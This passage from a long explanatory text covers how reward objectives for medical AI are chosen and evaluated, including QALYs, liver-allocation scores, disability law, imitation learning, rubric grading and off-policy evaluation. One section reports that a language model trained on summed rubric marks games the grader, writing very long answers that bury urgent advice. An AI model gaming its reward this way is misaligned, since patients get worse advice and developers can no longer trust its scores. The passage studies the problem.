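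The equal-value measure counts improvements in quality during years that the patient would have lived anyway, but it ignores quality during the added years, which makes it a poor guide to the choice of treatment. Suppose Joan could have 20 years in severe pain, at a quality weight of 0.4, or 19 years without the pain, at 0.6. The painful option scores higher on the equal-value measure, at 17 to about 16, but lower in QALYs, at 8 to 11.4. Using the equal-value measure can therefore lead to a treatment that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Beckstead and Ord describe the same objection to a proposal by Erik Nord, who would ignore quality weights when saving lives, provided the patients consider their lives worth living.

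*Severity weights* give priority to patients who stand to lose the most health. Since 2022, NICE has multiplied QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition deprives patients of a large number, or a large share, of the QALYs that people their age could otherwise expect. All three patients waiting for the bed will die without it, so they all get the weight of 1.7 and their order stays the same. The weights help Joan only against people with less severe conditions. For example, a chronic pain treatment that gains someone 13 QALYs would normally rank above Joan's gain of 12. With a weight of 1.2 for the pain treatment and 1.7 for Joan, she would rank higher, with 20.4 weighted QALYs to 15.6.

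*Equity-weighted sums* can change the order directly:

total = *w*₁ × QALYs₁ + *w*₂ × QALYs₂ + …

A weight of 1.5 for Joan would bring her level with Ruth. A weight of 2 would put her ahead of any non-disabled patient who would gain up to 26 years at 0.9. A designer could avoid setting such weights by hand by basing them on how much health each person has had over a lifetime. Ruth has had 45 QALYs so far, Joan 36 and Walter 67.5. If *H* is a person's lifetime total, the hospital could maximise the sum of log *H*, which makes a QALY count for more when it goes to someone who has had fewer. Maximising the sum of −1/*H* favours such people more strongly. The table shows how much saving each patient would add under each rule.

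| Rule | Ruth | Joan | Walter | Gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| QALYs gained | 18 | 12 | 9 | Ruth |
| Equal value of life years gained | 17 | 17 | 8.5 | Ruth or Joan |
| QALYs with NICE's severity weights | 30.6 | 20.4 | 15.3 | Ruth |
| Sum of log *H* | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Ruth |
| Sum of −1/*H*, times 1,000 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 1.7 | Joan |

Both lifetime rules favour people who have had less health, but they give different results for Ruth and Joan. Somebody has to decide how strongly to favour the worse-off, and that can't be determined from surveys of how bad it is to use a wheelchair. Lifetime rules also require information about past health that an intensive-care record is unlikely to contain.

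Fixed equity weights usually make no difference to decisions about one patient. Multiplying all of Joan's rewards by 1.5 would still leave her chemotherapy with a score below zero, and it wouldn't change which treatment is best for her unless the reward also subtracts costs.

### How the United Kingdom ranks patients for livers

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a predicted summary metric to decide who is offered a donated liver. Its National Liver Offering Scheme covers most livers from donors whose brains have died but whose hearts are still beating. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, before the scheme, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to need.

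For each available liver, the scheme calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the patients on the national list:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Two statistical models estimate the expected days of survival, one after a transplant and one on the waiting list. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* lists 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor among the inputs. According to the British Liver Trust, doctors offer the liver to the patient with the highest score and then decide whether it is suitable. The score is close to a QALY count that gives every living state a weight of 1 and ignores survival beyond five years. It does not directly penalise disability, so Joan's wheelchair would not lower her score unless it affected her predicted survival.

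The designers had good reasons to rank patients by benefit. Ranking by need alone can send livers to patients too ill to live long after a transplant, and ranking by survival after the transplant can favour patients who could have waited. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulations showed that ranking by benefit would reduce waiting-list deaths and maximise years of life across the population. Allen and colleagues report that waiting-list deaths fell in the first two years, without worse survival after transplants.

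This life-year metric has tended to favour older patients, although Harris expected such metrics to favour the young. Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, applied the score to data on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had similarly severe liver disease.

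| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The waiting-list model predicts that younger patients will survive much longer without a transplant than older ones, which lowers their scores. The score also counts no more than five years (1,826 days) of survival with a transplant, so it leaves out younger patients' main advantage, that they may live for decades after the operation. If a younger patient would live 25 years after the operation and an older one 12 (invented figures), counting lifetime survival would favour the younger patient by about two to one, reversing the order.

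The scheme may still be right to put older patients first. A patient who can survive two years on the waiting list may get a later liver, while one who has nine months may not. But the score compares a transplant now with no transplant, so it doesn't estimate the younger patient's chance of getting a liver later. A policy that modelled the whole sequence of offers could include that chance.

Patients with liver cancer can lose out for a similar reason. Their livers often still work fairly well, so a model may predict that they will survive for some time without a transplant, even though the tumour may soon grow too large for one. However, *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that cancer patients have had an advantage under other countries' rules, with shorter waits and fewer deaths, and that a single benefit scale would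 treat patients with and without cancer more equally. A lower rank for cancer patients could therefore be a modelling error or a correction.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 and later set up a review. It still offered livers through the scheme under its allocation policy from October 2025, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The review committee has since finished its work, and in late 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* named two people to lead the work of implementing the committee's recommendations. By then, the five-year limit had been in place for more than seven years.

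### When cost stands in for need

A metric can also be unfair because it measures the wrong thing for one group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

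An algorithm used to enroll patients in a care program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. At the score where the program enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Selecting patients by their health instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the developer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

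QALYs avoid this mistake because they measure health rather than spending. But a learning system still has to estimate how many QALYs a treatment will add, and unequal care can distort those estimates too. If one group got a drug late or without proper follow-up, it may appear in the records to work poorly for them, and the policy may then recommend it to them less often. Harris raised a related worry that a QALY rule would systematically disadvantage racial groups or one sex if their illnesses were expensive or hard to treat.

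### Legal limits in the United States

The United States has written part of the case against QALYs into law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a QALY threshold to decide coverage, payment or incentives. The provision, quoted by the patient organisation AAFA (2023), also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare, when negotiating drug prices, from using research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.

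These laws concern what Medicare pays for. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services also covers decisions made in hospitals, because it applies to any hospital, clinic or health plan that receives funding from the department. The rule implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in federally funded programmes.

Its provision on value assessment forbids these organisations from using a measure that places less value on extending disabled people's lives to deny people a service or offer it on worse terms. The department did not ban QALYs by name, and researchers can still use them. It also declined to forbid measures that value improvements in quality of life, because such measures often help disabled people. But it rejected the arguments that QALYs are only one step in a decision and that they compensate by giving more credit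 for improvements in quality.

A separate provision bars hospitals from denying a disabled patient appropriate treatment for another condition if they would treat a similar patient without the disability. The department gives the example of a doctor who refuses to put a man with Alzheimer's disease on a ventilator for pneumonia because the doctor thinks the man's life has no benefit for him. Doctors may still withhold treatment that would not work, or consider whether side effects outweigh the benefits. The department also says that hospitals rationing care in an emergency may not give disabled patients lower priority because of their long-term life expectancy. Replacing QALYs with unweighted life years would therefore not always solve the problem.

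The department also warned about SOFA, which many states planned to use to ration care during the COVID-19 pandemic. The score's brain component counts a patient as sicker if she cannot speak clearly or move on command. Someone with cerebral palsy may always have had those difficulties without being more likely to die of pneumonia, so a hospital may have to adjust her score. The department says Section 504 already covers algorithms and artificial intelligence, but it has postponed more detailed requirements. A separate rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care.

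Both the treatment and value-assessment provisions survived the changes of autumn 2026. On 23 September, a federal court in Texas struck out the rule's requirements to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting, such as at home instead of in an institution. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had declined to defend those requirements. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not list the provisions on treatment and value assessment among those struck out, and the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026) confirms that the settlement behind the order did not change the rest of the rule. On 30 October, the health department issued a revision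 that excludes gender dysphoria "not resulting from physical impairments" from the definition of disability. This affects who is protected but not how hospitals may value life extension. The disability rights group DREDF (2026) condemned the revision and argues that an agency cannot override the statute.

A federally funded hospital that used QALYs to rank Joan below Ruth would probably violate both provisions. Following the policy's advice against chemotherapy could also be unlawful, since the policy advises against it only because the metric gives less value to extending Joan's life. Choosing between two pain treatments for Joan by their effect on her quality of life would be much safer legally.

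A designer could reduce the risk by giving every year of life the same base value and adjusting it only for the benefits and harms of treatment. With a base value of 0.85, six more months are worth 0.425 to each woman, which is more than the 0.35 lost to side effects, so the policy recommends chemotherapy to both. This method would still rank Joan lower for a bed if her injury shortened her predicted lifespan. The department has not endorsed any method.

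## Taking the objective from clinicians and patients

Joan's doctor could advise her on chemotherapy without calculating QALYs, by weighing the extra months against the side effects and asking what she wants. A designer could try to train a policy on this kind of judgement instead of a health metric. The result would depend on how good the judgement is and how much of it the training method captures.

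### Choices, reasons and verdicts

A computer could learn from at least three forms of clinical judgement. A doctor's *choice* is the treatment she gives, such as the vasopressor dose in the record. Her *reasons* are why she gives it, for example that more fluid would collect in the patient's lungs. Her *verdict* is her opinion of a plan that someone else proposes.

A doctor's choices, verdicts and reasons can conflict even for one patient. She might prescribe her second choice because the pharmacy has run out of the first, yet give a colleague a low rating for proposing the same drug. Hospital records contain huge numbers of choices but few verdicts, and they include reasons only where somebody wrote them down.

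A researcher can compare clinicians' judgement with a metric by showing them pairs of plans for the same patient and counting how often the plan they prefer also has more expected QALYs. This agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher also knows how often clinicians agree with each other. If each clinician independently picks the plan most clinicians prefer 80% of the time, any two of them agree on 68% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A metric that agreed with individual clinicians 68% of the time would then agree with them as often as a colleague does.

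### How far to trust clinicians

Clinicians notice things that no metric includes, such as a patient's fear of surgery or a family that cannot cope at home. They can also recognise a bad plan that scores well on the metric. For example, the AI Clinician's recommendation to restart vasopressors in a recovering heart patient looked wrong as soon as anyone compared it with her medical notes.

But clinicians also make mistakes. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023), 89 dermatologists assessed images of skin lesions. Without a computer's help, they gave the correct diagnosis 68.0% of the time and chose the best management 57.4% of the time. They recognised 62.4% of the melanomas, the most dangerous cancer in the study.

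Dermatologists probably do better in practice, where they can examine and question the patient. The study also scored each decision against the true diagnosis, which the dermatologists did not know. Removing a suspicious mole that turned out to be harmless therefore counted as a mistake, and monitoring, one of the four options, was never the best answer.

Experts also disagree about how cautious to be. Ten of them told Barata and colleagues how likely cancer had to be before they would monitor or remove a lesion. The researchers applied these thresholds to 524 patients with many moles, who had a total of 55 early melanomas. With the median thresholds, a computer would select 14 of the melanomas for removal, and 13 patients would lose more than three harmless lesions. With the lowest thresholds that any expert gave, it would select 27 melanomas, but the number of patients losing more than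 three harmless lesions would rise to 98. Neither setting is a mistake, so a designer who wants to follow expert judgment still has to choose which experts to follow.

### Imitating recorded choices

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to do what clinicians did. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, adjusts the policy π to make the recorded treatments as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all recorded states *s* and treatments *a*

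A policy trained to imitate doctors does not need a designed reward. If 70% of doctors gave a low dose in some state, the policy learns to give a low dose with a probability of 70%. A designer can instead make it always take the most common choice, which removes individual lapses. If doctors are right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the most common choice will nearly always be right, but if they share a bad habit, the policy will follow it every time.

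Some developers train policies to imitate only the treatment of patients who survived, but *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this treatment can also include bad decisions.

Developers often report how closely a policy agrees with clinicians, but agreement cannot show that the policy improves on them. Suppose doctors choose the better of two treatments for 70% of patients. A perfect policy would agree with them 70% of the time, while an exact copy of their decisions would agree 100% of the time and improve none of them. A policy that was also right for 70% of patients, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the doctors', would agree 58% of the time. Close agreement may be reassuring about safety because the policy stays near current practice, but evidence about patient outcomes is needed to tell whether the disagreements are improvements.

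### Inferring what clinicians value

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make the clinicians' choices the best ones, or nearly so. A policy trained on that reward can then pursue the clinicians' apparent goal more consistently than they did. But many rewards fit the same choices, so designers have to restrict the candidates. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all treatments equally good.

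*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) considers only objectives that are weighted sums of changes in a few measurements. These include SOFA, lactate and blood pressure, as well as blood oxygen and clotting time, which a separate analysis had found to be the most important for predicting death. The program inferred the weights from the records of 14,012 patients. Because the method only weighs the listed measurements, it can reveal that doctors care more about lactate than about blood pressure, but not that they care about an unlisted factor such as pain.

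Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, studied a single choice between two treatments that affect two outcomes. Their example is bipolar disorder, where an antidepressant may relieve depression but trigger mania. Let *Y* be relief from depression and *Z* freedom from mania, and let ω be the weight on depression, between 0 and 1. The value of a result is

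*U* = ω*Y* + (1 − ω)*Z*

The program first uses patients' records to predict *Y* and *Z* under each treatment. For any ω, it can then work out which treatment is best for each patient. Luckett and colleagues assume that doctors choose this treatment with some probability ρ. If the doctors' choices match it for *m* of *n* patients, the likelihood of those choices is

ρᵐ × (1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

which is highest when ρ is *m*/*n*. The program tries many values of ω and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. Suppose that, among 100 patients, a weight of 0.25 explains 80 of the doctors' choices and a weight of 0.75 explains 60. The program settles on 0.25 and concludes that doctors choose correctly 80% of the time. In the full method, both ω and ρ can vary with a patient's recorded characteristics.

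A policy trained on the inferred value can do better than the doctors it learned from. In one simulation with 500 patients, the doctors were right 60% of the time and their decisions had an average value of 0.37. The learned policy reached 1.88, compared with 1.90 for the best possible policy. But the simulation matched the method's assumption that doctors have the right goal and sometimes fail to achieve it.

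Real doctors may also be wrong about what a drug does. If they overestimate the risk of mania, they will prescribe too few antidepressants. The method will then give mania too much weight, and the new policy will prescribe too few as well. Luckett and colleagues treat the inferred weights as patients' preferences, which is reasonable only if doctors know those preferences and act on them. Differences in preferences between patients are also hard to detect. In simulations with 500 patients whose preferences differed, a statistical test detected the differences in only 53% or 68% of runs, depending on their size.

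### Sorting good decisions from bad ones

Smart Imitator does not assume that doctors nearly always choose well, so it first labels the quality of each recorded decision. In the more successful of its two sepsis versions, a decision gets one point if the patient's SOFA score then rises, one if lactate rises above 2, and one if blood pressure falls below 65. A decision is labelled bad if it has more points than the average for patients in a similar condition.

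The program trains one policy to imitate the bad decisions and a second to imitate the rest, then mixes the two equally to make a third. It learns a reward that ranks the second policy highest, the mixture in the middle and the first policy lowest. The final policy maximises this reward, so its decisions can differ from any the doctors made.

Perera and colleagues estimate that 11.9% of sepsis patients would die under the final policy, compared with 21.4% under their doctors and 14.8% under the best competing method. They derived these figures from expected returns, as in the brain injury study, so the figures are weak evidence that changing treatment would save lives.

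The labels are a more basic problem. Clinical experts helped write the criteria, but no clinician judged the individual decisions. The method therefore inherits the faults of organ-failure scores as well as the habits of doctors. For instance, starting noradrenaline raises the SOFA score, so it counts against the doctor who starts it. A diabetes version labels a decision as bad if two measures of blood sugar both rise, but never because blood sugar falls, even dangerously.

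### Asking experts for the numbers

Designers can also ask clinicians to state the rewards. Barata and colleagues used a table in which dermatologists assigned a reward to every combination of true diagnosis and computer diagnosis. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole carries a heavier penalty than the reverse.

A model trained only to classify images detected 61.4% of melanomas. Further training with the reward table raised this to 79.5%, and average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. The dermatologists also did better with the reward-trained model's help, recognising 83.9% of melanomas and choosing the best management 65.3% of the time. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so these results show an improvement on clinicians, which measuring agreement with clinicians could not do.

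A reward table implies a threshold for treatment. Suppose removing a melanoma is worth 9 points more than leaving it, and removing a harmless mole is worth 1 point less than leaving it (invented figures). If the probability of melanoma is *p*, removal is better when

9*p* > 1 − *p*

or when *p* is above 10%. Experts who gave consistent answers would therefore produce similar decisions whether they stated rewards or thresholds.

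The two sets of answers from the ten experts led to quite different decisions. When the options included local treatment, the reward-trained model mismanaged 13.4% of cancers and precancers, and the model with thresholds mismanaged 5.2%. For the patients with many moles, the reward-trained model would remove 34 of the 55 melanomas, compared with 14 for the median thresholds. It would also monitor 3,045 harmless lesions. Imperfect training may explain part of the difference, but experts may also find it hard to express their judgement as points. A table at least lets others see and debate the numbers.

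### Marking language models against a rubric

Conversations with patients vary too much for a table to cover. Developers of language models that act as clinicians therefore often write a *rubric*, or list of marking criteria, and use a second language model to apply it.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model on simulated consultations of up to 60 turns. Another language model played the patients, some of whom hid important facts or played down their symptoms. In one case, a woman with swollen lips mentions only "a blood pressure pill". The system has to ask for the drug's name to learn that she started lisinopril two weeks ago, which explains the swelling.

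At the end of each consultation, the system submits a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes. The marker scores the consultation on 26 criteria, most of them from 1 to 5, and the program averages these into six scores between 0 and 1. The reward is

*R* = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Penalties include 3 points for a dangerous action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient who is hiding an addiction, and 2 points for inventing clinical information. Long consultations lose up to 1 point, because without this penalty the system went through every possible symptom. The total penalty cannot exceed 3 points.

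Although the designers meant to put management and diagnosis first, perfect notes and a perfect style together add as much reward as a perfect diagnosis. One dangerous action cancels the reward for an otherwise perfect consultation, but because of the cap, a second one does not reduce the reward further.

Training raised the average management score on new routine cases from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. On cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the system missed warning signs less often (31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%), but the rate at which it underestimated urgency hardly changed (4.0% before training and 4.5% after). The marking system that supplied the reward also produced these scores, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their automated marking favours the trained model.

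Clinicians' judgments are better evidence. In a blinded comparison on 97 clinician-designed cases, physicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and its management plan in 75.3%. On a separate test built from real hospital records, the trained model diagnosed 60.0% of cases correctly and the original model 53.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These comparisons were between the model before and after training, so they cannot show that either version is better than a doctor. The simulator also did not model what treatments do to the body. A plan earned reward for matching what the grader expected, and the physicians also judged how good the plans looked.

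Adding up criteria can also make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model trained on medical rubrics with the marks simply added together. Its score on the detailed rubrics of a health benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by practising clinicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model marked both sets. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. One was that the advice to get medical help should not be buried in a long text.

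The researchers found the cause by editing the original model's answers before any training. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, so an answer could omit that advice and still score higher by naming an extra item.

Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not help. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also withholds a group's marks for serious faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 on the clinicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. Even when every criterion in a rubric is sensible, simply adding up the marks leaves out a clinician's judgement about which criterion matters most for a particular patient.

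### Letting the patient set the trade-off

A patient might not share the priorities of the clinicians who wrote a rubric or a reward table. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, found a way to leave one weight open until after training. Let *r*₀ measure relief from symptoms and *r*₁ freedom from side effects. The reward is

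*r* = (1 − *d*)*r*₀ + *d* × *r*₁

A patient with *d* = 0 cares only about symptoms, and one with *d* = 1 only about side effects. Training a separate policy for every value of *d* would be impossible, because there are infinitely many. But the return is a sum of rewards, so for any fixed policy it is also a straight line in *d*:

*G* = (1 − *d*)*G*₀ + *d* × *G*₁

The program only has to find which line is highest at each value of *d*. The table presents four pairs of numbers from Lizotte and colleagues as four drugs for a final decision.

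| Drug | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6*d* | *d* is below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1*d* | *d* is between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5*d* | *d* is above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1*d* | Never |

A and B are equally good where 0.8 − 0.6*d* = 0.5 + 0.1*d*, which gives *d* = 3/7, or about 0.43. The same calculation for B and C gives 0.75. Drug D is never best, because B is better on both measures.

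A patient doesn't have to name a value of *d*. Her doctor can explain that A is best unless a point of side effects matters to her at least three-quarters as much as a point of symptoms, and that C is best only if it matters more than three times as much.

Earlier decisions take more work because their value depends on what happens later. The best value at the final decision is a chain of straight segments, which bends at 0.43 and 0.75 in this example. The program values an earlier treatment by adding its immediate reward to the average of these chains over the conditions the patient might be in next. That average is another chain, and it bends only where one of the original chains does. If the best drug changes at 0.43 and 0.75 in one condition and at 0.60 in another, the program has to compute the average only at those three points and at 0 and 1. It then compares the earlier treatments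 and repeats the process back to the first decision.

The number of bends grows quickly in theory, but Lizotte and colleagues found it manageable in simulated trials with 1,290 patients and three decisions, each among three treatments. Valuing the first treatment typically involved about 3,200 bends, which the program calculated in less than six seconds.

### Offering a list of treatments

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) compared this approach with a more permissive one on data from a trial of antipsychotic drugs. The trial randomised most of its 1,460 patients with schizophrenia to one of five drugs, so doctors' habits did not distort the comparison of the first drugs. Patients could later switch to another drug. The study used two rewards, one based on symptoms and the other on body mass index, since many antipsychotics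 cause weight gain.

The program ranked an average of 2.26 of the five drugs best for at least one possible value of *d*. For many patients, the only two were olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better on weight.

Lizotte and Laber argue that this rules out too much. Suppose one drug scores 9 for symptoms and 1 for weight, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4.9 on both. No value of *d* makes the third drug best, because one of the others always has a weighted score of at least 5. Yet a patient who wants to avoid a bad result on either measure would choose it. Fixing *d* also means assuming that her preferences never change, even though gaining 15 kilograms may change how much she minds gaining weight.

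Their alternative is a *set-valued policy*, which returns a list of treatments for the patient and doctor to choose from. In its basic form, it removes a drug only if another does better on both measures, and it lets patients follow different preferences at the next decision. An average of 4.14 of the five drugs stayed on the list, so the policy gave patients little help in choosing.

Even this rule can remove a drug for a trivial reason. It removes a drug that scores 4.6 on both measures if another scores 4.9 on both, although the patient may not notice the difference and may be allergic to the better drug. Lizotte and Laber therefore considered ignoring differences below some margin. A drug would then be removed only if another was noticeably better on one measure and not noticeably worse on the other.

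The rule can give inconsistent lists. Take a margin of 0.5 and three drugs that score (4.9, 4.9), (3.0, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6). The first removes the second, and the second removes the third, but the first doesn't remove the third, which is 0.7 better on weight. The third drug therefore stays on the list only if the second wasn't included in the comparison. Lizotte and Laber instead remove a drug only if another is at least as good on both measures and noticeably better on one. They use the looser rule to warn that a drug may be a poor trade-off.

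They also tested a more cautious list, which keeps a drug only if no alternative beats it, whatever the patient chooses from the list later. It contained 2.56 drugs on average, a more useful number for a conversation with a doctor.

Patients can still trade off only the outcomes that the designer measured. In this analysis, for example, they could not take drowsiness into account. The body weight measure also rewards the thinnest patients most, so a patient who was already underweight would appear to benefit from losing more weight.

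### Fixed objectives and patients' choices

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that medical AI should be "value-flexible", meaning that it should respond to each patient's values. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She warned that fixed, hidden value judgements in such a system could make medicine more paternalistic again. A man with throat cancer might see surgery at the top of a list and take the ranking for a medical fact, without knowing that it depends on how heavily the system weights a longer life against keeping his voice.

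One reply is that every system needs default weights, and patients can depart from them. Many people don't want to set weights when they are ill, and weights from a population survey may be a reasonable place to start. Patients can also still refuse the treatment the policy recommends.

But refusing a treatment does not change the objective. If the man declines surgery to keep his voice, a policy trained to maximise survival will recommend whichever remaining treatment offers the longest life, even if it also threatens his voice. The reply therefore works only if he can see and change the default objective and the policy then recalculates all its later recommendations. Lizotte and colleagues' method makes this possible for a trade-off between two outcomes.

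The sedated woman with sepsis cannot adjust anything. Her family or an earlier statement of her wishes might indicate how she would weigh survival against lifelong dialysis, but often the default will apply.

Adjustable weights also cannot be used to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. If Ruth and Joan could each set the value of a year of her own life, both would have a reason to set it as high as possible, so the hospital would have to choose those weights for them.

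## Testing a reward on recorded patient data

Whoever sets the weights, a developer still has to find out which policy scores best under them. The fifth premise of the case for QALYs is that the developer can do this from recorded patient data. The records would have to contain the outcomes that the reward counts and show how patients would have fared under treatments their doctors did not choose.

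Developers try to fill that second gap with off-policy evaluation, usually by weighted importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation.

### Counting some patients more than others

*Weighted importance sampling* keeps each patient's recorded return but changes how much that patient counts. A patient's weight compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to give the treatments she received:

*w* = product, over all her decisions, of π(*a* | *s*) / μ(*a* | *s*)

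Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives treatment *a* in state *s*, and μ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that doctors do. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the returns:

*V* = (*w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

In an invented example, 100 patients each get two doses of a drug. Doctors choose a high dose 20% of the time, and the policy would choose it 80% of the time. Each high dose multiplies a patient's importance weight by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The return is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

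| Doses | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| One high, one low | 32 | 24 | 1 | 32 |
| Low, low | 64 | 52 | 0.0625 | 4 |

Under their doctors' care, 80 of the 100 patients survived. The survivors' weights add up to 64 + 24 + 3.25, or 91.25 out of 100, so the method estimates that 91% would survive under the policy. But if one of the four patients on two high doses had died, the estimate would be 75%, and the policy would look worse than the doctors, whose survival rate was 80%.

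Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as biased but consistent, meaning its average error shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. They prefer it to the unweighted version, which is unbiased but gives less stable results.

### How many patients the estimate rests on

The *effective sample size* converts the weights into an equivalent number of patients:

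effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size in the example is 10,000/1,056, or about 9.5, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from nine or ten patients who had followed the policy. Riachi and colleagues explain that the largest weights go to courses of treatment that the policy would often choose but doctors rarely chose, so the effective sample can be far smaller than the number of patients in the records.

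Long courses of treatment make this worse. If a policy always recommends one specific dose, a patient gets a weight of zero as soon as her doctor gives a different one. Suppose doctors give the recommended dose at 70% of reviews. Over the eighteen reviews of the first three days, only about 16 patients in 10,000 would receive it every time.

Developers often respond by softening the policy, as Tang and Wiens describe, so that it occasionally picks another dose at random. More patients then get some weight in the estimate, but the estimate applies to the softened policy rather than the original. If the softened policy has a 1% chance of departing from the original recommendation at each review, about 17% of patients would be given a different dose at least once in eighteen reviews.

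Another precaution is to reject any policy whose effective sample size is too small. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) used a minimum of 200 when choosing between sepsis policies. This prevents the worst cases, in which a few patients who happened to survive determine which policy scores best. But at a survival rate of 80%, a sample of 200 still gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 percentage points either way, which could hide a worthwhile improvement in survival.

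### Working backwards from the last decision

*Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return to expect if a patient in state *s* gets treatment *a* and the policy makes every later decision. The program goes through the recorded steps many times, moving each estimate towards

*r* + γ × (average of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over the treatments *a*′ that the policy might choose in the next state *s*′)

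In another invented case with two doses, unstable patients survive 80% of the time if their second dose is high and 60% if it is low. Stable patients survive 90% of the time on either dose. Under a policy that chooses the high dose 80% of the time, the value for an unstable patient is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the value for a stable patient is 0.90.

If a high first dose leaves 70% of patients stable, its value is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.76, or 0.858. If a low first dose leaves 50% stable, its value is 0.83. The average, weighted by how often the policy chooses each dose, is 0.852, so the predicted survival rate is about 85%.

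Every patient contributes to this estimate, even if nobody received the policy's whole sequence of treatments. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) therefore describes the method as more stable than reweighting when a policy differs greatly from doctors' practice. But the prediction depends on the model's accuracy. If doctors almost never gave unstable patients a high dose, the model extrapolated the 80% survival figure from other patients.

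Some developers don't evaluate the policy separately and instead report the values that the learning system computed for it during training. Those values tend to be too high, because the system favours treatments whose benefits it has overestimated. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) compared values from about 450 training runs on stroke records with those from fitted Q-evaluation, and found that the training values were 5 to 131 times as large.

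### The AI Clinician and its critics

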